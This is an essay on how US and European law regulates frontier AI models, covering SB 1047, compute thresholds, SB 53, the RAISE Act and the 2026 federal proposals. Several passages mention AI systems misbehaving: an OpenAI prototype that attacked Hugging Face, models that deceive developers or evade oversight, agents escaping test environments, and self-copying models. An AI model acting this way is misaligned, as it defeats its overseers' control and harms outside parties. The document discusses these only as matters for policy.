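The amendments helped small open-source teams a lot by adding the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which no agency could lower. The developer of the original open-weight model was in a harder position, because it had to take reasonable care over copies that others might alter.

The original developer would be responsible for a copy of its model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered. Yet a model's behaviour can change after far less. In June, the Assembly committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change its models after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as much text. The committee wrote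 that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range.

SB 1047 would have let a state body revise the limit from 2027. The August amendments confined liability to harm that the developer had caused or "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favours the bill, predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the model.

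That test would clear the developer of a weak model. It wouldn't settle the hard case, where someone spends $2 million turning a very capable open-weight model into an expert on dangerous viruses. Building such a model from scratch would cost far more, so releasing the weights surely helped. The court would then have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published gpt-oss. A developer that ran such a test and found little danger could cite the result. But if the test showed serious danger, the developer could not rely on filters or account monitoring to reduce it, because neither works once someone has downloaded the model. The bill banned the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it might have banned open release altogether above some level of ability, though nobody knew where a court would set that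 level.

Some people would welcome such a limit. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that it makes no sense to spend public money on competing with China in AI and then let China download some of the most powerful American models. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought the August changes did little to address the problem, calling them "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

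Much of the harm to open source would have been indirect. A start-up that adapts a free model would have had no duties under the bill, but it needs somebody to publish that model. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, pointed out in his message to Newsom that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations have already trained. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest Llama models because of the legal risk, thousands of teams with no legal duties would have lost a resource they used.

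### How much would compliance cost?

Ng predicted in TIME that companies would need "armies of lawyers", but he gave no figure. A covered developer would have needed a safety plan, tests, a yearly audit and a yearly statement signed by a senior officer. It would also have had to keep its records for five years after withdrawing the model.

The Assembly committee called these requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures the developers already claimed to follow. Current and former staff of leading AI companies also signed a statement calling such tests and safeguards "feasible and appropriate", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). One signatory, Rob Keele, was head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI and would have had to deal with the bill himself.

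For a developer that does follow such procedures, the bill would mostly add the costs of auditors and legal advice. A developer that only claims to follow them would have to spend more, but the public would also benefit more.

The costs would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a company that spends $5 billion a year on training would pay an extra 0.2 percent. A challenger with $100 million for its first big model would pay an extra 10 percent, and might decide to stay just below the threshold instead.

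### Do large companies want these rules?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to benefit themselves, for example by supporting rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Ng told the senators that large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to "pull up the ladder" behind them. Fortune (2024) noted that many people had become suspicious when Sam Altman asked Congress in May 2023 to regulate AI.

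But most of the largest companies didn't act as if SB 1047 would protect them. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. IBM opposed it outright, Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, and Meta had "concerns". Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against it or members of trade groups that were, though members don't necessarily agree with everything their trade group says.

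OpenAI said the bill could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). A lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Microsoft, Google and Meta each sent lawmakers a lengthy letter about the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

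Investors who spoke up for start-ups had mixed interests too. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener in a letter that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in a competitive industry. Transformer points out that the firm and the start-up investor Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI.

The exceptions were Anthropic and Musk. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and Musk endorsed it without much enthusiasm, as Pluribus News reports. Anthropic sells closed models, so it could gain from a law that discouraged open ones. But in July it had asked for the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and to drop enforcement before any harm occurred. Those changes would have made compliance cheaper for its rivals as well, which suggests it wasn't trying to shut them out.

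A rule can also protect large companies from competition even when they don't want it to. The $100 million threshold kept small start-ups out of the bill, but it didn't help a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, warned that the bill would entrench the largest developers for roughly this reason. Transformer reported that large AI companies were opposing the bill through the Chamber and other groups, so the Chamber probably wasn't mainly concerned with helping their competitors. Its argument is still reasonable, and it supports keeping fixed costs low or phasing in the duties as a company grows.

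Ng also feared that the bill's new regulator, a Frontier Model Division with a five-person board, would attract lobbyists and might extend the duties to small teams. The August amendments removed the division and gave its most important work to an existing agency. They kept the board and expanded it to nine members, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, and no member could have a financial interest in a company it regulated.

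One August amendment may have helped large companies by removing a rule on pricing. The bill's first version required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers, which would have made it harder for a developer to offer a favoured partner a secret discount. Calvin says Wiener removed the rule because start-ups and larger companies had both warned of unintended consequences.

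### Is training compute like horsepower?

Ng told the senators that regulating large models makes no more sense than regulating high-horsepower motors. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could go into a dangerous medical device or help to steer a nuclear weapon. Likewise, both small and large models can give bad medical advice.

He is right about medical advice, and a compute threshold would be a silly way to regulate it. But SB 1047 was about harms that require unusual ability, and training compute is more informative about those. Governments do sometimes regulate by engine power. European rules limit 16-year-olds to motorcycles below a certain power, though a careless rider can kill someone on a weak one.

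Training compute also differs from horsepower because it measures what went into a model, not what comes out. It is more like the number of hours a student has spent studying. Developers can estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

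6 × (1 × 10^12) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 10^26 operations

SB 1047's threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, which is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens. A model with half as many parameters would therefore reach the threshold with twice as many tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If a trillion-parameter model at the threshold instead used 50 billion parameters at a time, training it on the same number of tokens would take a twentieth as many operations, far below the threshold.

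A legislature might still use compute to decide which models to cover. The developer knows the figure before training, when duties such as guarding the weights need to begin, and anyone can check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. The bill's threshold would also have exempted almost every developer in 2024.

Developers whose models crossed the threshold had to run tests and take precautions, but the models were not banned. If a covered model turned out to be harmless, the developer had wasted only the cost of these measures. Missing a small model that is dangerous is a more serious mistake, and it is becoming easier to make.

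### Why small models can slip through

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed fell to a third every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations could have exempted GLM-5.3, one of the most worrying models of 2026. Even if the model used all 320 billion of its parameters for every token, Z.ai would have had to train it on about 52 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

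The state agency's power to lower the operations threshold would have extended coverage less than it seems to, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing to be covered. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 operations cost $10 million, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more models. As computing got cheaper, the dollar condition would have exempted larger and larger models. The Assembly committee recognized part of this problem and noted that only the legislature could fix it.

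Distillation is another way around the threshold, because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers. In an early example that The Batch described, Arindam Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-4's answers to train Orca 2, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Orca 2 averaged 66.9 percent on six reasoning tests, compared with 50.3 percent for WizardLM, a model of similar size, and 67.7 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is roughly ten times as large. It still trailed GPT-4, which scored 79.0 percent.

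These tests measured reasoning, not dangerous abilities, but the legal problem is the same. Under the final text, only copies of a covered model could be derivatives, so a new model trained on a covered model's answers would not have counted, however much ability it had gained from them.

A user can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^15 operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it instead spends a million tokens trying different approaches and checking them, it needs about 2 × 10^18. It might find a software flaw it would otherwise have missed, but its training compute hasn't changed.

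These weaknesses matter less if the aim is to give defenders an early warning, because the most expensive models usually gain a new ability first. But a threshold that covers only those models would do little about the cheaper ones that gain the ability later.

### What could replace a compute threshold?

A law could cover models according to what they can do, as the first version of SB 1047 partly did. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well on standard tests as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The second rule would have covered small models as they improved, and would have answered much of the horsepower objection. But a level of ability that only a few companies could reach in 2024 may be within reach of a small start-up a few years later, which would then have had the same duties as Google. By June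 the bill no longer contained this rule.

The certificate that the committee abolished had also sorted models by ability, because a developer could get it by showing that its model would be weaker than one already known to be harmless. Abolishing the certificate solved the catch-22 but made the bill depend more on compute.

Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would be more precise than general benchmarks. But a developer can run them only after at least partly training the model, which is too late for duties that start before training. Small developers might also have to pay for the tests to learn that the law doesn't apply to them, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered has a reason to test less thoroughly.

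Revenue is much easier to check, and a company can't reduce it by training more efficiently. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers that make less than $500 million lighter reporting duties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. But revenue alone is a poor indicator of danger. A new laboratory may have $2 billion from investors and a very capable model before it has any customers, and a supermarket chain may have billions in sales without having its own model.

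A law could instead place duties on companies, for instance on any that spend more than a certain amount each year on developing AI. A single safety plan would then cover everything a company does, including prototypes it never means to sell, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. Officials wouldn't have to decide whether each fine-tuned version was a new model. Bank regulators similarly examine a whole bank instead of approving each loan.

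Ng would presumably object, because this would still regulate research and development. But the workplace safety rules he cited as a good example also apply to whole companies.

Each option would miss some developers and burden others without good reason:

| What triggers the duties | When a developer knows | What it can miss | Whom it can burden needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient or distilled models | The developer of a large but harmless model |
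| Tests of ability | During or after training | Abilities the tests don't reveal | Small developers that have to pay for tests |
| Revenue | Before training | Rich laboratories with few customers | Large companies whose models are weak |
| A company's spending on AI | Before training | Capable models from small companies | Large companies doing low-risk research |

Legislators could use a company's spending to decide whether it needs a safety plan and good security, and use tests to decide how carefully it must release a particular model. A newcomer with one harmless model would then have to do little more than show that the model was harmless.

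The difficult case is a ten-person company that spends $2 million distilling a model that turns out to be very good at hacking. Any threshold for compute, revenue or spending high enough to spare ordinary start-ups would also exempt this company. A test of hacking ability could identify the model, but only if the law required thousands of similar companies to run the test, and most of them would find nothing.

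## How have lawmakers divided duties between models and uses?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, was close to what Ng later asked for. It sorted uses of AI by risk, placed the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and policing, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and millions of people began using a product that wasn't built for one particular purpose. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models.

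### Europe's compromise

France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly over. In a joint paper, they argued that the Act should regulate applications rather than the technology itself, because the risks lay in the applications. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, with no fines at first. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and where it fails.

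France and Germany each had an AI company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also made a serious argument that if the law holds the seller of a medical tool responsible for its safety, the seller will want a model it can test and control, and developers will compete to supply one.

That should work fairly well for reliability, because customers will pay for it. It works much less well for biological weapons, because few customers would pay more for a model that refuses to help with viruses.

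The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 regulates both uses and models. Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

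The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. Developers of these models must also test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model weights. The Commission can add a model below the threshold for other reasons, including its reach, so European law makes limited use of Ng's idea of counting users. The Act presumes that a model's reach is high once at least 10,000 European businesses have access to it.

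The Act defines systemic risks partly as ones that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which is much the same reason Anderljung and colleagues gave for starting with the model. Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, gives examples:

- major accidents and disruption of critical sectors
- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
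- offensive hacking
- loss of control, including models that copy themselves or train other models
- interference with critical infrastructure through the tools a model can use
- harmful discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy

This list is much broader than SB 1047's. Ng would handle most of the harms in its last group through laws on use, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context applies to that group.

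The European duties also may not cover a model before release, because they depend on the developer putting it on the market. Recital 97 generally excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product it supplies and don't affect people's rights. The OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for sale, so it would probably have fallen outside the Act.

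These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. France and its allies did get a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the mandatory duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that the Commission had appointed a 60-member scientific panel to support enforcement. The panel includes Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

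### What Newsom's veto accepted and rejected

Part of Newsom's veto message resembles Ng's argument. Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

That second complaint is only partly right. SB 1047 put its duties on the developer, so a company that used a covered model to write recipes would have had none. But the developer might have passed its costs on to every customer, and a model withheld from release would have been unavailable for recipes too.

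Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. His warning is a reason to regulate more models, whereas Ng wanted to regulate none. It is hard to meet both objections with one bill, because a law limited to high-risk deployments would not cover a small but dangerous model that nobody had deployed yet.

Newsom disagreed with much of the bill's opposition about waiting for harm. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected the idea that the state had no role in national security risks from AI. He wanted better evidence about what models could do and how they were likely to develop. For the meantime, he pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

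According to Fortune (2024), the governor called for a future bill that focused only on AI deployed in high-risk settings, and asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li to work out new safeguards. Li had opposed SB 1047, but her group's June 2025 report recommended that frontier developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, and that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. These measures can all apply to a model that nobody has put to a high-risk use.

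### The attempt to stop the states

In May 2025, while Li's group was finishing its report, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have made the report largely pointless by stopping states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Ng was disappointed. In a letter in The Batch that month, he argued that lobbyists are most likely to get bad rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood, and that a moratorium would have given regulators time to learn which risks were real. He criticised New York's RAISE bill, which the legislature had just passed, for the same reasons he had criticised SB 1047. But he approved of Texas paring back its AI bill to deal mainly with particular uses.

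Supporting the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is awkward for someone who wants the law to regulate applications, because the text covered AI systems and automated decisions as well as models. It exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, but it would have blocked Colorado's rules on hiring and housing, and probably much of the Texas law that Ng liked. States have written many of the US laws on how people use AI, so a moratorium without federal rules to replace them would have left both models and many applications less regulated.

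Ng could answer that a pause is worthwhile if most of the laws it stops are bad. But that argument concerns the quality of state legislators and doesn't depend on any difference between a general-purpose technology, such as a motor, and an application, such as a blender.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, would fail the test he set in his message vetoing SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, whether or not anyone has deployed them in a high-risk setting. His main objection to SB 1047 was probably that its duties were too heavy, since the duties are what changed most in SB 53.

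SB 53 kept the published safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to release a model. All frontier developers, large or small, must publish a report about a new model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects staff who warn about catastrophic risks.

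The legislature dropped the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit, the general duty to take reasonable care, and the penalties that rose with the cost of training. A violation of SB 53 now costs at most $1 million, which is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $300 million.

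A developer violates SB 53 mainly by failing to publish something the law requires, publishing something false, or not following its own framework. The law therefore largely avoids Ng's complaint about liability for other people's misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, the developer has violated SB 53 only if it broke one of these rules. The law's weakness is that a developer can comply by writing an unambitious framework and following it.

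SB 53 also covers models that large developers use internally. A developer's framework must address the risk that such a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries aren't public, but they let the state learn about these risks before a product is released.

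SB 53's incident rule is narrower. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if that causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer, but that clause requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, which a company's lawyers could dispute past the 15-day reporting deadline.

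New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The Senate's earlier text required large developers to have a written safety plan in place before deploying a frontier model. The version the legislature passed in June also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's changes removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

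The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which adds outside audits of whether a developer follows its own framework, as Transformer notes.

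### How Washington restricted two models without an AI law

In early June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order that Ng cautiously welcomed. It lets developers volunteer frontier models for government testing and give early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Transformer, Dean Ball called the order a mistake because he thought it was building what a licensing system would need. The policy analyst Dave Kasten worried instead that, even with testing before release, the government might not know about models that developers were using internally. He pointed out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew it existed.

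About a week later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory export-control directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods, such as advanced chips, to other countries.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, but did not demand a general shutdown. The government cited national security, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes the directive by its effect, as an order to withdraw the models.

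The government relented within three weeks. By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and let companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that both models were due to return with the Commerce Department's permission.

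This order fits neither Ng's proposal nor a typical frontier AI bill. It applied to two named models after their release, and it restricted people by nationality, regardless of how they used the models. A French citizen in Chicago looking for a recipe lost access, as did a foreign spy. Ng would want a rule against the spying, while Senator Wiener would have wanted the models tested before release.

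It also shows that defeating a frontier AI bill doesn't keep the government away from models. Officials can still use older powers, with less warning and no standard that a developer could have met in advance. This gives opponents of regulation a reason to consider supporting a statute that limits those powers. The order could work only because Anthropic hosts its models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the House began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the draft's part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

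The bill, H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the ones below it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
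| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

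The bill uses compute to determine which developers it covers and developer size to determine how much each must do. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill applied only to "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new officer in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

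The spending test covers some companies that a revenue test alone would miss, but not all of them. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, spends $2 billion on a very capable model and sells nothing. It has no revenue, so it stays in the lowest tier and needs no safety framework or audit. If it doesn't release the model, it has nothing to publish, because the only report it must publish is due at release. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

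The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines those incidents more broadly than California does. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, and any theft of weights. If the prototype that attacked Hugging Face was large enough to be a frontier model, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

Audits usually check whether a company did what it promised, but the bill's verifiers would also have to decide whether the promised measures were adequate. The bill defines measures as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

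Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail until its developer reduced the risk.

Ng's point that AI has countless good uses would therefore count in a developer's favour under this bill. But nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size is enough to change the result in this example. The rule also lets large benefits for a model's customers offset a risk to people who never use it.

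A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

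Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. So the bill would give the government a new power but might have made the June order against Anthropic harder to issue. An official could still argue that an export control rests on different grounds.

### Federal rules for models, state rules for uses

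The FRONTIER Act would place almost all its duties on developers, which is roughly the reverse of Ng's proposal. A hospital that uses someone else's model in a diagnostic tool, a bank that uses one to judge loans and a landlord who uses one to screen tenants would have no new federal duties.

The bill would leave the regulation of models to the federal government and the regulation of applications to the states. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, and it is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

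There is a good case for that boundary. Developers release a model to the whole country at once, so different testing rules in each state would cost a lot and add little safety. Hospitals, landlords and employers already follow state laws, and states can learn from one another's mistakes, perhaps including Colorado's.

Courts would have to decide hard cases. Suppose a state required companion chatbots to pass a test of whether they encourage self-harm, and one company both trained the model and ran the chatbot. Its lawyers might argue that the test was a duty on a developer. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the "development" of models for three years, and Transformer reported fears that this would remove some child safety laws without an adequate replacement. The July bill addresses those fears by explicitly preserving laws that protect minors and limiting the ban on state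 laws to duties about catastrophic risk.

Some safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the June draft because it barred states from strengthening their own frontier laws. Others thought that building federal expertise quickly was worth accepting this restriction.

### Who could block a model?

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarised reporting by Reuters, lists the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune leads the Senate majority and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee.

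Two years after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 as too strict, senior Republicans were discussing a draft national law that would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, a power SB 1047 did not give to any official, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

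Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's ranking Democrat (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026), published her own framework on 7 October. She wants the federal standards agency NIST to write safety standards, and an independent audit to confirm that each covered model meets them before it is released (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

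Cantwell's list of dangers includes AI agents that escape from secure test environments, a danger that no bill included in 2024. She would have separate standards for open-source models. She also wants human oversight of consequential AI, protection for children and support for workers, so her framework covers some uses as well as models.

The weakest of these proposals on blocking came from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a confidential draft that the company had circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. OpenAI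 had gone further in June, asking for mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but its proposal, quoted by Transformer, opposed letting the evaluators "approve or block deployments".

These differences matter most when time is short. Suppose a tester finds on Friday that a model can design a dangerous virus, and the developer plans to publish the model's weights on Monday. Under Cantwell's framework, the weights stay private until an auditor approves them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a stop over the weekend and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to persuade a judge, and an order issued on Tuesday would come too late to prevent the release.

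An official who can stop a release over a weekend can also do it on poor evidence or to punish a company the government dislikes. A harmless model might then go unused for weeks while its developer goes through a hearing. Requiring a judge's approval first protects developers from this. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, a few days' delay in blocking it may be tolerable.

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

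None of the federal bills had become law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The Senate negotiators had published no text by 14 September, and two weeks later *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election.

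| Measure | Who bears the duty | When it applies | What it attaches to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Developers that market models in Europe | From release, with some steps earlier | Model | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | By release, and during internal use | Model and company | In force |
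| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | By release, and after incidents | Model and company | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| June export order | Anthropic | After release | Two named models and their users' nationality | Lifted |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in three tiers | During development, at release and in internal use | Model and company | Introduced, not passed |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | During design and at release | Model | No law; talks stalled in September |
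| Cantwell's framework | Mainly developers of covered models | Before release and continuously afterwards | Model, with some rules on uses | Principles, not a bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | During evaluation, and when a catastrophe is imminent | Model | Leaked; Anthropic promised changes |

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Cantwell may well chair the Commerce Committee, which would make a vote on her idea of an audit before release much more likely. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.
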